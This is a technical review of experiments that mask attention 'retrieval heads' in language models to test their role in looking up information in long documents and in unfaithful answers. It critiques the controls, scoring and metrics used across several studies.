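The researcher should choose the heads on one set of inputs and test them on another. A head may score well because it responds to particular words in the needle, such as "Dolores Park", and a test with the same needle would then show a large effect that doesn't carry over to other documents. Wu and colleagues wrote new needle tests for the masking stage. Gema and colleagues held out 800 runs of NoLiMa, the benchmark whose questions share little wording with the needle. Shan and colleagues generated new prompts from fresh random seeds. Testing with new needles and questions is stricter than moving the old needle to new positions.

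The next step is to test the intact model, because masking can't lower its score much if it already fails most of the tests, and masking a few heads may have no visible effect if it passes them all by a wide margin. Bayram ran into the second problem with OLMo-2-7B, which found the needle every time, even when Bayram took the 30 highest-scoring heads one at a time and zeroed 16 of each head's 128 dimensions. One remedy is a finer measure, such as the fall in the log-probability of the answer's first token, which Kadir and colleagues recorded. It can show that the model has become less likely to give an answer before the answer itself changes.

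The researcher then masks more heads step by step. Gema and colleagues masked 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Testing only one number of heads can mislead badly. Bayram used a milder intervention, which zeroed only the dimensions carrying long-range position information (an eighth of the total) in a growing share of the retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5-14B, recall (the share of needles the model found) fell by 0.045 when the intervention covered 30% of the 101 detected heads, by 0.585 at half of them and by 0.975 at all of them. A researcher who stopped at 30 heads would have concluded that they hardly mattered. In Mistral-7B, recall fell by 0.005 at 31% of the heads and by 0.69 at 100%.

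At each step, the first comparison is to mask the same number of randomly chosen heads. It is best to draw them from heads that are not on the list, and to draw several sets, because one set may happen to include an important head. Gema and colleagues drew from all heads, so a random set of 50 from the 1,152 in Qwen3-8B would contain about two of the top 50. This overlap matters little when the effect is large. The intact model scored 0.401 and the model with random heads masked scored between 0.358 and 0.402, so a difference of 0.03 between two ways of choosing heads means little.

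Heads drawn at random from the whole model are a weak control when the chosen heads cluster in particular layers. For example, the top LOCOS groups in Qwen3-8B all lie in six late layers, but only about a sixth of randomly drawn heads would fall in those layers. If masking any 50 late heads disrupted the model, this control would not reveal it. Drawing a random head from the same layer as each chosen head solves this problem.

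Shan and colleagues used layer-matched controls when they tested how models count. They scattered records through a text of about 10,000 tokens and asked the model to count them without reasoning first. In Qwen3-8B, masking the 32 heads that spread the most attention across the records changed the model's count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, while masking 32 random heads from the same layers changed it by 4.0%. In Gemma-4-E4B, masking six heads changed the count by 24.7%, against 6.0% for the controls. These figures include any change from the intact model's answer, even a correction, so they show that the heads affect the count but not how often masking makes it worse.

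A layer-matched control can also reveal that the detector picked the wrong heads. When Bayram applied the position intervention to half of the detected heads in Mistral-7B, recall fell by 0.14. The same intervention on an equal number of other heads from the same layers reduced recall to zero. Bayram attributes this to the detection method, which picked heads by where their attention peaked just before the answer. It apparently missed many of the heads that did the copying, and some of these ended up in the control group. Bayram then chose heads by how much they attended to the needle while the model produced the answer. Intervening on these heads reduced recall to zero, while intervening on the control heads left it at 1.00. Both runs used a single random seed. Control heads described as "non-retrieval" are only heads that the detector did not pick, so they may include heads that do the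 copying.

The last comparison is with other tasks, since a mask that ruins everything is weak evidence about lookup. Kadir and colleagues measured how much removing each head hurt three tasks that don't need the field being looked up: naming the website's category, explaining what "IP" stands for and doing a sum. They subtracted the average damage on these tasks from the damage on the lookup and kept only heads with a positive result. The first two tasks used the same record as the lookup, so they also test whether the masked model can still handle a prompt that contains the document.

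### From incomplete answers to invented ones

Wu and colleagues masked heads in order of retrieval score. With 50 heads masked, the needle score of every model they tested fell below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. They describe 50 heads as about 5% of the total, which is right for LLaMA 2 7B, with 1,024 heads, but the figure is about 3% for a model with 1,600 heads, such as LLaMA 2 13B.

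Once Wu and colleagues had masked the heads with scores above 0.4, the model typically began to give incomplete answers, which mentioned the sandwich but not the park. As they masked more heads, invented answers became more common. This fits the finding that many weaker heads copy only certain phrases, since the remaining heads would copy part of the needle at first and eventually none of it.

This order affects how a researcher should score the answers. "Eat a sandwich" is incomplete, but the document supports it, so it isn't a contextual hallucination. A needle score of 50 could come from a model that gives half of every answer or from one that gets half the answers right and invents the rest. Wu and colleagues illustrate the progression with examples but don't count how many answers of each kind the model gave at each step. Those counts would be more useful than the average score for research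 on unfaithful answers.

### Complete and partial collapse in two models

In a version of the needle test, Bayram hid a sentence in the text of an old book and asked the model for the passphrase. The sentence read "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random letters and digits. An answer counted as right only if it contained the exact code.

| Model | Heads masked | Intact | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
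|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 of 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 of 784 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The contrast with random heads is very sharp, partly because of the scoring. As Bayram acknowledges, a model that gets four of the five characters right scores zero, so the exact-match rule can't detect the stage of incomplete answers that Wu and colleagues saw. The texts were also short, at 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens with 50 samples at each length, whereas Wu and colleagues used up to 50,000 tokens when they looked for heads. Both models found the code every time before masking, so the results don't show what the heads do when the lookup is hard. Bayram ran the models in a compressed 8-bit form, which barely changed the list of heads when tested on OLMo-2. The random heads were not layer-matched.

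The partial result for Qwen2.5 has at least two possible explanations. The model may have other ways to find the code, or the list may have missed some of the heads that matter. The second seems quite likely. Bayram compared the list with one based on attention during the answer, and for Qwen2.5 the two lists had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.22. Two lists of equal length with that similarity share about 36% of their heads. Bayram did not repeat the full masking with the other list.

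Bayram's results also suggest that the kind of masking matters. Silencing 58 heads in Qwen2.5-7B left recall at 0.58. Zeroing only the 16 of 128 dimensions that carry long-range position information, in the top 30 heads, lowered it to 0.31. The first figure is an average over the three text lengths and the second is for texts of 4,096 tokens only, so they aren't strictly comparable, but it's still odd that the smaller intervention did more harm. This is possibly because a silenced head writes nothing and leaves other heads to do the copying, while a head with damaged position information may keep writing and copy the wrong text. OLMo-2 showed the opposite pattern, with recall at 0.885 after the smaller intervention and zero after the full one.

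### Masking the LOCOS heads

Gema and colleagues masked heads in six models and scored the answers to the NoLiMa questions with ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the correct answer, and divides its length by that of the correct answer. The scores for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

| Heads chosen by | 5 heads masked | 50 heads masked |
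|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score, from ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score, from NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

The intact model scored 0.401, so it missed many answers, but everything it got right depended on the LOCOS heads. In four of the other five models, masking 50 LOCOS heads also brought the score close to zero. Qwen3-32B kept 0.077, perhaps because it has several times as many heads as Qwen3-8B, so 50 is a much smaller share. The rise to 0.428 in the table is no larger than the variation among the random sets, so it probably doesn't mean that masking those heads helped.

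Masking the same heads also lowered scores on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though less steeply than on questions that avoid the needle's wording. The result for Qwen3-8B therefore means that the heads found by the retrieval score matter less on a task where copying the attended word gives the wrong answer, not that the score finds the wrong heads in general.

#### The circularity objection

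LOCOS selects heads because their output raises the correct answer's logit, so masking them might lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. The experiment would then only confirm the selection rule. To test this objection, Gema and colleagues also masked the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer's logit, but mainly from tokens outside the needle. If the objection were right, masking these heads should do as much damage. The model's score instead stayed close to the intact model's, as it did when they masked random heads.

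This reply is weaker than it looks because a head can also get a negative score by reading the needle and lowering the logit of the answer, as Gema and colleagues note in an appendix. Masking such a head should not hurt performance, so one would expect part of this result even if the objection held. It is unclear how many of the bottom 50 heads do this.

The attention-only version of LOCOS gives better evidence because it selects heads without using the answer's logit. Masking 50 heads chosen this way lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, a drop that the selection rule doesn't guarantee.

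#### Factual recall and arithmetic

To check that the heads are specific to lookup, Gema and colleagues gave the masked models three tasks that don't need a document. They asked which country a city belongs to, put 100 popular factual questions such as "Who is the mother of Jesus?", and set sums such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed close to that of the intact models while the NoLiMa score collapsed. They summarise the contrast in a dissociation score for each number $k$ of masked heads:

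$$DS(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

where $R$ is the NoLiMa score, $P$ is the average accuracy on the three other tasks and the subscript 0 marks the intact model. If masking took the NoLiMa score from 0.401 to zero and the other accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85, the dissociation score would be 1 − 0.06, or 0.94. LOCOS reached the highest peak of the methods compared in all six models. A method that does more damage to NoLiMa gains on this score automatically, so the peaks partly repeat the masking results.

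The three tasks use short questions that stand alone, but heads that attend evenly to a text of thousands of tokens might add much more noise than heads that attend evenly to a ten-word question. ROUGE-L can't rule this out, because it gives zero both to a fluent answer with the wrong name and to gibberish. The same scrambling did little harm in the random sets, which is some reassurance, but most of those heads were in other layers. A question about the same long text whose answer didn't depend on the needle would be a stronger test. Bayram used something similar for the position intervention, measuring perplexity (how badly a model predicts the next token) on ordinary text of 4,096 tokens. Perplexity rose by 0.9% in OLMo-2 and by 10% in Qwen2.5-7B, so the intervention was nearly harmless to general prediction in the first model and less so in the second.

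#### MuSiQue and BABILong

Gema and colleagues next masked the same 50 heads on two benchmarks they had not used to choose the heads. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The BABILong tasks require tracking an object through a story. In one example, Daniel takes a football to the bedroom, drops it, picks it up again and goes to the kitchen, and the model has to say where the football is. The text mentions every possible place many times, so the model can't find the answer by simple copying.

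Masking the LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Across all six models and both benchmarks, it lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight of the twelve cases. Masking random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05 in eleven of the twelve.

The comparison with the retrieval score was less one-sided than on NoLiMa. Masking the LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the twelve cases. On MuSiQue, masking heads chosen by the retrieval score did more damage in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues suggest that questions spanning several paragraphs need both literal and less literal copying. On BABILong, masking the heads chosen by the retrieval score slightly raised accuracy in three models. The best method for identifying retrieval heads thus depends on the task as well as the model, so researchers should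 run the masking test on the kind of task they plan to use. Tests on news articles and summaries raise further scoring problems.

#### The exception of Gemma-3-27B

In Gemma-3-27B, masking the heads picked by attention-only scores lowered the NoLiMa score more than masking those picked by LOCOS. With 20 heads masked, the score was 0.118 for the attention-only list and 0.369 for the LOCOS list. The LOCOS list brought the score close to zero only at 50 heads, where the attention-only list still gave a lower score.

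LOCOS ignores what later layers do to a head's output. To check whether this shortcut caused the exception, Gema and colleagues recalculated the scores with the tuned lens. The corrected list closed much of the gap when they masked many heads, but it did less damage than the original LOCOS list when they masked few. The shortcut can therefore explain only part of the exception. Gema and colleagues conclude that in this model a head's attention to the needle predicts its importance better than any of their measures of what it writes. Trying both the LOCOS and attention-only lists on a new model would be sensible, since the attention-only score needs no extra runs.

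### When masking a head does little

A small effect from switching off a head doesn't prove that the head has no function, because later layers can compensate for its missing output. Gema and colleagues raise this possibility for some first-layer heads in Gemma-3-12B, which score highly on LOCOS but did not stand out when the researchers tested heads one at a time.

Masking heads together can reveal some heads that look unimportant on their own because other heads do the same job. Kadir and colleagues compared two ways of searching for the heads that look up network records in five Qwen and Gemma models. One method tested heads individually and selected 20. The other built up a group, adding at each step the head whose removal did the most further damage with the earlier choices already masked. It stopped at ten heads or when the additional damage became small.

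Only three to five heads were on both lists in each model, yet Kadir and colleagues report that masking the heads on either list did equal damage. They ran each search once per model, so some of the difference between the lists may be chance. The records were also only a line or two long, which makes the lookup much easier than finding a sentence in a long document. But if two largely different lists can do the same damage, a successful masking experiment identifies one set of heads the model depends on, and there may be others.

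## Checking the result on real documents and on unaided errors

Needle tests differ from everyday use in two ways. They place the answer in unrelated text rather than among related passages, and the model fails because a researcher has masked some of its heads. In everyday use, a model may get the answer wrong with every head working. Masking experiments on news articles, summaries and multi-paragraph questions address the first difference. To address the second, researchers have to examine what the heads do when an intact model fails.

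### Questions about documents

Wu and colleagues built a question set from recent news articles, which the model was unlikely to have seen in training. They had GPT-4 write a question and answer based on a paragraph from each article, then masked heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Masking random heads had no significant effect, but masking retrieval heads reduced the F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1%. In the text, they don't specify how many heads they masked to get each figure, or whether the figures are percentage points or shares of the original score.

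The result shows that the heads matter when the surrounding text is on the same subject as the answer. F1 also falls when an answer is incomplete, so it doesn't measure how often the masked model became unfaithful. Each answer came from a single paragraph, so the task was still a lookup.

*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) covers tasks where the evidence is more spread out: questions over several documents, the multi-paragraph questions of MuSiQue, and a citation task. In both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, masking the top-scoring heads consistently hurt performance more than masking the same number of randomly chosen heads (averaged over three draws).

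Sun and colleagues used a stricter control, comparing copying heads with neighbouring heads from the same layers. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which human annotators have marked the unfaithful ones. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they replaced the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random noise, which spreads a head's attention roughly evenly over a long text, and measured how improbable the faithful responses were under the model. Noise in the copying heads affected this measure significantly more than noise in 32 neighbouring heads. However, the 32 copying heads may include some copy-suppression heads, because the score used to choose them ignores the sign of the trace.

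Lin and colleagues masked a different set of heads at each token while Llama-3.1-8B answered HotpotQA questions. At each step they ran the model once, noted which heads gave a large share of their attention to the supporting facts, and generated the token again with those heads masked. This did far more damage than masking the same number of heads from a fixed list or at random. But the method picks whichever heads are attending to the facts at each step, so the result mostly shows that the model has to read the facts to answer. It is weaker evidence on whether particular heads specialise in reading them.

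### Summaries and altered documents

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested masking on a wider range of tasks in *DeCoRe*. The paper is mainly about a decoding method, but an appendix gives the scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with masking alone. They ranked heads by Wu and colleagues' retrieval score and set the output of the top 10, 20 and so on up to 100 to zero. The table gives the scores for four tasks.

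| Task | Intact | 10 retrieval heads masked | 10 random | 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 random | $r$ (retrieval) | $r$ (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, factual consistency | 47.6 | 36.6 | 44.5 | 17.1 | 28.5 | −0.93 | −0.94 |
| NQ-Open, with a document | 69.7 | 64.3 | 69.5 | 56.6 | 66.5 | −0.86 | −0.97 |
| NQ-Swap, with an altered document | 60.6 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 39.0 | 54.7 | −0.64 | −0.94 |
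| TriviaQA, no document | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 52.6 | 47.0 | −0.98 | −0.97 |

The last two columns give the correlation between the number of masked heads and the score, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line but not how steeply they fall. TriviaQA has the strongest correlation for retrieval heads even though it has the smallest drop in score. The curves are captioned as results of the decoding method, apparently by mistake, since the correlations match the scores for masking alone.

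The researchers tested summaries of 1,000 BBC articles from the XSum dataset, using an automatic scorer called factKB to rate how consistent each summary was with the facts. Masking 100 retrieval heads cut the score by almost two thirds. Masking random heads also caused a steady decline, but the results varied widely between random sets. With 50 heads masked, the score averaged 32.3 for random heads, with a standard deviation of 14.7, and was 26.0 for retrieval heads, so some random sets must have lowered the score as much as the retrieval heads did. The retrieval-head score was more than one standard deviation below the random average only at 10 and 100 heads.

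The high variance makes the difference between the two averages harder to trust. If anything, this weakens the case that retrieval heads matter more, although Gema, Jin and colleagues take the variance as a sign that they do. Part of the variance may come from retrieval heads in the random sets, since a random set of 100 would contain about four unless the researchers excluded them.

A second measure, ROUGE-L, gives better evidence that masking retrieval heads produces fluent but unfaithful summaries. It measures overlap in wording with a reference summary, and was 19.9 for the intact model, 19.5 with 100 retrieval heads masked, and 17.1 with 100 random heads masked. Masking retrieval heads sharply reduced factual consistency but barely changed this overlap, whereas masking random heads reduced both. A third measure, BERTScore, which compares meanings, fell by about the same amount in both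 conditions, so the contrast doesn't appear on every measure.

The clearest result is on NQ-Swap, where another name replaces the correct answer in each document, so a model that answers from memory gets the question wrong. Masking only ten retrieval heads lowered the score by 17.7 points, while masking ten random heads raised it slightly. The score then stayed between 39 and 47 however many more retrieval heads the researchers masked. A sudden drop followed by a plateau fits a straight line badly, which explains the weak correlation of −0.64. Random masking produced a stronger correlation because the decline was slower but steadier. This doesn't mean that random heads matter more for NQ-Swap.

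Switching off the same ten heads lowers the score by only 5.4 points on NQ-Open, where the documents are unaltered. The model can answer 29% of those questions without a document, so its answers from memory probably mask some of the effect.

On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall without a document, masking 100 retrieval heads did less harm than masking 100 random heads. This supports the view that retrieval heads are specific to reading. However, masking ten retrieval heads also lowered the share of prompts in which the model followed every checkable instruction, such as a minimum word count, from 70.2% to 62.7%, while masking ten random heads lowered it to 68.6%. With 100 heads masked, the results for retrieval and random heads were about equal. Retrieval heads may help the model refer back to its instructions as well as to a document.

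Gema, Jin and colleagues also cite MemoTrap, which tests whether a model can resist completing a memorised phrase, as evidence that the heads are essential for following instructions. Their figures don't support this. The intact model scored 65.9, and with 40 to 70 retrieval heads masked it scored between 66.8 and 68.5.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MuSiQue. When the model had to answer directly, masking either retrieval heads or random heads barely changed its scores. When it reasoned step by step first, masking retrieval heads lowered its scores substantially. The masked model missed information in the question and reasoned from made-up premises.

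They suggest that direct answers come from knowledge stored in the MLP layers, while each reasoning step has to refer back to the input. That is plausible for exam questions but less convincing for GSM8K, where even a direct answer depends on numbers in the question. A 7-billion-parameter model asked for immediate answers to multi-step problems probably gets few right, so masking can't lower its score much.

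Gema, Jin and colleagues ran MuSiQue with and without its paragraphs, which helps separate reading from reasoning. The scores below are again for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| MuSiQue condition | Intact | 50 retrieval heads masked | 50 random | 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs, direct answer | 58.8 | 46.7 | 55.7 | 38.9 | 48.3 |
| Paragraphs, step by step | 69.8 | 47.4 | 64.9 | 23.3 | 44.8 |
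| No paragraphs, direct answer | 7.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| No paragraphs, step by step | 14.6 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 |

When the model was given the paragraphs, masking retrieval heads hurt both direct answers and step-by-step ones. Without the paragraphs, masking them did no more harm than masking random heads, even when the model reasoned step by step. We would expect some difference there if the heads were important for looking back over the model's own reasoning. For this task, at least, the heads seem to matter because the reasoning has to draw on a document. In GSM8K, the question serves as that document.

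With the paragraphs, step-by-step answers also lost more than direct ones, possibly because errors accumulate. If an answer needs four lookups and each succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed only about 66% of the time.

When the same 20 retrieval heads were masked for both, step-by-step reasoning scored 57.9 and direct answering 49.5. Reasoning fell behind only when 60 heads were masked. Gema, Jin and colleagues remark that reasoning did worse than direct answering with only 20 heads masked, but that is true only if the direct answers come from the intact model, which scored 58.8.

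### Documents that arrive as images

Many real documents reach a model as scanned pages or slides. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) describes finding retrieval heads with needle tests that mix text and images, then masking those heads while the model answers questions about long documents. Scores fell from 48.2% to 5.7% on MMLongBench-Doc and from 71.2% to 8.9% on SlideVQA. Masking random heads instead lowered them to 32.2% and 52.6%. The retrieval heads clearly matter more, but masking random heads still cut scores by a quarter to a third, which suggests that masking this many heads also does general damage.

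Retrieval heads found using only text may matter less when a model reads document images. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) reports that masking the top 20 text retrieval heads lowered scores on two sets of questions about document images by 9.2% and 7.3%, though it had a large effect on questions about plain text. Masking 20 heads chosen for reading text in images lowered the document-image scores by nearly 20%. Anyone testing a model on scanned documents should therefore use scanned documents to find the heads.

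### Answers that change when the model is asked again

Some wrong answers appear only after the model has given the right one. Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*. The model answered a question about a needle (a fact inserted into a longer text) in a text of up to 5,000 tokens. The researchers then asked it to say "yes" or "no" to whether it was sure. With no heads masked, it stood by its answer in 315 of 400 cases. Masking up to 30 of the top retrieval heads gradually lowered that number, but masking random heads lowered it by a similar amount. The researchers conclude that retrieval heads are not primarily responsible for keeping the model's answers stable.

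This seems right, but we learn little about copying from it. The model's first answer is already in the conversation when the second question is asked, and "yes" isn't a word from the needle, so the model may not need to use the document again. The two declines may also have different causes, since masking random heads sometimes produced incoherent replies (12 with 30 heads masked) and masking retrieval heads produced none.

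Singha Roy and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the words "yes" and "no" when the model wrongly abandons a correct answer. On a new set of needles, masking five of these heads raised the share of "yes" replies from 67.5% to 82.5%, while masking 20 lowered it to 54.0%. These figures have no random-head control.

The heads could have been pushing the model towards "no" in general. To check, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the conversation, so that the correct reply was "no". The model said "no" every time, with or without masking, but this test was easy. On other benchmarks, the masked model also said "yes" slightly more often after wrong answers, so some of the gain in stability was probably just greater confidence.

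The study also revealed a problem with the original method for finding retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues' code started the needle with a special marker that normally opens the whole input, and their paper doesn't mention it. When Singha Roy and colleagues removed the marker, the number of heads scoring above 0.1 fell from 42 to 34, and the number above 0.5 fell from four to two. The top head barely changed, but the order of the others did. The researchers suspect that some heads were partly responding to the marker. Anyone reusing the code should remove the marker before listing retrieval heads.

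### Where the heads attend when nothing is masked

Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 39% of the NQ-Swap questions wrong with no heads switched off. On the needle test, Wu and colleagues linked unaided errors like these to retrieval heads that attended to the first token or the wrong passage, and they report that the heads were always active when the model found the needle. They give examples of these failures but don't report how many followed each pattern.

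Sun and colleagues reached a different conclusion about Llama-2-7B-Chat. In Llama-2-7B they had found that 1,006 of the 1,024 heads (98%) had lower external context scores, on average, when the response was unfaithful. This score compares the source tokens a head attends to most with the token the model generates, using the model's final hidden states for both. A low score can mean that the head attended to the wrong text, or that it attended to the right text and the model then wrote something else. The difference appears in nearly all heads, which suggests that it reflects the response as a whole more than any failure specific to the copying heads.

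To distinguish the two possibilities, they took RAGTruth cases in which the model had produced an unfaithful response and proceeded as follows.

1. They split the source document into passages with a standard text-splitting tool.
2. They averaged the attention scores over each passage while the model was generating the unfaithful words, and selected the passage with the highest average.
3. They gave GPT-4o the document, the response, the unfaithful words, the annotated type of conflict and the reason for it. They then asked whether the selected passage could support the existence of the conflict.

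GPT-4o answered yes in 77.5% of cases and no in the rest. Sun and colleagues infer that the heads usually attended to the right passage but the model lost the information afterwards.

The result is suggestive, but the method has several weaknesses:

* **No baseline.** If a document has only three passages, picking one at random would be right at least a third of the time. The same measurement on faithful responses would also help, because if the model attended to the right passage in 80% of those, 77.5% would tell us little about what went wrong.
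* **A coarse unit.** In the Ebola vaccine example, the passage about the approval would count as correct even if the model attended to "Ebola" and "vaccine" and ignored "approved".
* **Unspecified heads.** The appendix describes the attention of the whole module and doesn't say how it combines the heads. If it averages all 1,024, the few dozen retrieval heads could have been idle without affecting the result much.
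* **A leading question.** GPT-4o saw the explanation of the conflict before it judged the passage, which may have made it more willing to say yes. Sun and colleagues report no human check of these verdicts.
* **Invented claims.** A claim that the document never mentions has no passage that contradicts it, so the procedure suits contradictions better than inventions.

Wu and colleagues' observations don't necessarily conflict with this result. Their needle tests ran to tens of thousands of tokens, while the articles and sets of search results in RAGTruth are much shorter. The main difficulty may be finding the passage in a long text but using it in a short one. Testing this would require applying the same measure to the same model at several lengths.

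### Finding the passage without using it

Sun and colleagues suggest that copy-suppression heads could explain the lost information. If copying heads raised the score of "approved" and suppression heads then lowered it, the model could output "rejected" even though it had attended to the right sentence.

They offer this as a possibility but don't test it. A test would need to identify heads that attend to the right passage and make its words less likely, mask them where the model was unfaithful, and count how many responses became faithful, using layer-matched heads as the control. It should also include cases where the model was already faithful, since suppression heads might be useful there. Other explanations would predict the same 77.5%. The heads could have written the passage's topic instead of the needed word, or they could have copied correctly but too weakly to overcome what the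 MLP layers added.

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) provides separate evidence that models can find information without using it, which the paper describes as "know but don't tell". It describes training simple classifiers, called probes, to identify from a model's hidden states where the wanted information is in the input. On a task of finding the right key-value pair, there was always a layer from which a probe could locate the pair almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly or said that the information wasn't there.

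The reported probe accuracy comes from whichever layer did best, so it is a generous estimate of how well the model locates the answer. A probe can also detect information that the rest of the model never uses. Still, if a probe can detect where the answer is but the model can't give it, the failure must come at least partly after the model has located the answer.

A successful probe doesn't show that the retrieval heads worked. An early layer might mark the right position while the heads that should copy from it attend to the first token. The probe would then succeed even though the model failed, and Wu and colleagues' account would be correct. The probe would also succeed if the retrieval heads attended to the right position but later layers overrode them, in which case Sun and colleagues' account would be correct.

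Restoring the heads' output could help decide between the two. The researcher would take a question that the model answers correctly with the needle at one depth and wrongly at another. During the wrong run, they would replace the retrieval heads' output with their output from the correct run and see whether the answer changed. Kadir and colleagues used a similar insertion to test network lookups, although theirs transfers output between two different questions.

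If restoring the heads' output repairs an answer, that output was enough to fix the error. This wouldn't prove that the heads had been idle, because a stronger signal might also overcome suppression or stored knowledge. The researcher should therefore record where the heads attended before the repair. If they were attending to the first token and restoring them fixes the answer, idle heads are the likely cause. If they were attending to the right words and restoring them changes nothing, the problem probably lies in other components. The proportion of errors of each kind would be more informative than any single example.

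## Separating copying from the model's stored knowledge

A model can contradict the document because its heads copied too weakly, because its stored knowledge favoured a different word too strongly, or both. The output looks the same in each case. Suppose that, for the text that gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, the copying heads normally add 3 to the logit of "2001" while the MLP layers add 2 to the logit of "1998". If nothing else favours either word, the model writes "2001". It writes "1998" if the heads add only 1, or if the MLP layers add 4. It also writes "1998" if the heads add 2.4 and the MLP layers add 2.6, although neither change would be enough alone.

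Sun and colleagues tried to measure copying and stored knowledge separately. Their method, ReDeEP, gives each attention head an External Context Score and each MLP layer a Parametric Knowledge Score. They consider only cases in which the document is accurate and relevant, so a faulty source can't explain the error. They also note that a conflict between document and memory doesn't always lead to an unfaithful answer, and they treat conflict and unfaithfulness as different problems.

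### The External Context Score

This score is meant to reflect both whether a head attends to the right part of the document and whether the model then uses that part. For one head and one generated token $n$, the score is calculated as follows.

1. Rank the source tokens by the attention that the head pays them from token $n$, and keep the top 10%.
2. Average the final-layer residual stream states of those tokens to get a vector $e$.
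3. Take the cosine similarity between $e$ and the final-layer state of token $n$.

In symbols,

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \frac{e \cdot x_n^{L}}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x_n^{L} \rVert}$$

where $x_n^{L}$ is the state of token $n$ after the last layer. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

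The model uses a token's final state to predict the next token. It expects "Park" after "Dolores" in both the answer and the source, so the two states should be similar. A high similarity score is a reasonable sign that the answer follows the source, though a faithful paraphrase may well score lower than a word-for-word copy.

The head enters the calculation only in the first step, when it picks the tokens. The calculation doesn't use its OV circuit or its output, so two heads that pick the same tokens get the same score even if one copies them and the other writes nothing useful. The top 10% of tokens are also ranked only within the document, regardless of how much attention the document gets in total. A head that puts 99% of its attention on the first token of the input, outside the document, and spreads the remaining 1% over the source still has a top 10% and still gets a score. Wu and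 colleagues saw retrieval heads in roughly this state when their models made things up, and the External Context Score wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

The top 10% can also be a large set. In a 600-token document it contains 60 tokens, and the average of their states is likely to be fairly similar from one head to the next.

### The Parametric Knowledge Score

For the MLP layers, Sun and colleagues use the logit lens. They read off the model's distribution over next words just before an MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, and again just after. The score is the distance between the two distributions:

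$$\mathcal{P}_n^{l} = \mathrm{JSD}\left(P \,\Vert\, Q\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$P$ is the distribution before layer $l$'s MLP and $Q$ is the distribution after it. $\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert M)$ is the sum over all words of $P \ln (P/M)$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), if they have no words in common.

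Suppose a model is summarising the article about the Ebola vaccine and has written "The regulator". An MLP layer then changes the prediction like this:

| | "approved" | "rejected" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the MLP layer ($P$) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After the MLP layer ($Q$) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average ($M$) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The first term is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.45) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.45), which is 0.173 − 0.122, or 0.051. The other words contribute nothing because their share is the same throughout. The second term is also 0.051 by symmetry, so the score is 0.051.

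If the example is reversed, so that the MLP layer moves the model from "rejected" to "approved" and corrects the summary, the score is still 0.051, because the divergence is the same in both directions. An MLP layer that strengthened the right answer, raising "approved" from 0.60 to 0.90 and leaving 0.05 for "rejected" and 0.05 for everything else, would score 0.069, more than the layer that introduced the error. So the score measures how much an MLP layer changes the prediction. Interpreting that change as "parametric knowledge" relies on the working assumption that MLP layers mostly store facts.

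Comparing new scores with the published ones also requires checking the scale. In one plot, Sun and colleagues multiply the score differences by ten million, so the actual differences are tiny compared with the 0.051 in the example. Their code may average over the 32,000 vocabulary tokens where the formula sums over them, which would account for much of the gap.

### Correlations on RAGTruth

Sun and colleagues calculated both scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the training set of RAGTruth. For 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the average External Context Score was higher on faithful responses than on unfaithful ones.

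They then asked whether the heads with the clearest signal were the copying heads. Across the 1,024 heads, a head's copying score had a Pearson correlation of 0.41 with the difference just described, and 0.46 with a second measure of the signal, which was how closely the head's External Context Score tracked whether each response was faithful. These correlations are moderate. Squared, they mean that the copying score accounts for about 17% and 21% of the variation between heads in the two measures.

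Sun and colleagues describe the copying score as a sum of two ranks, with the most copying-like heads ranked first. Taken literally, this gives strong copying heads low scores, so a positive correlation would mean that the signal was strongest in the heads least like copying heads. They presumably reversed the ranks before calculating the correlations, but anyone repeating the analysis should check.

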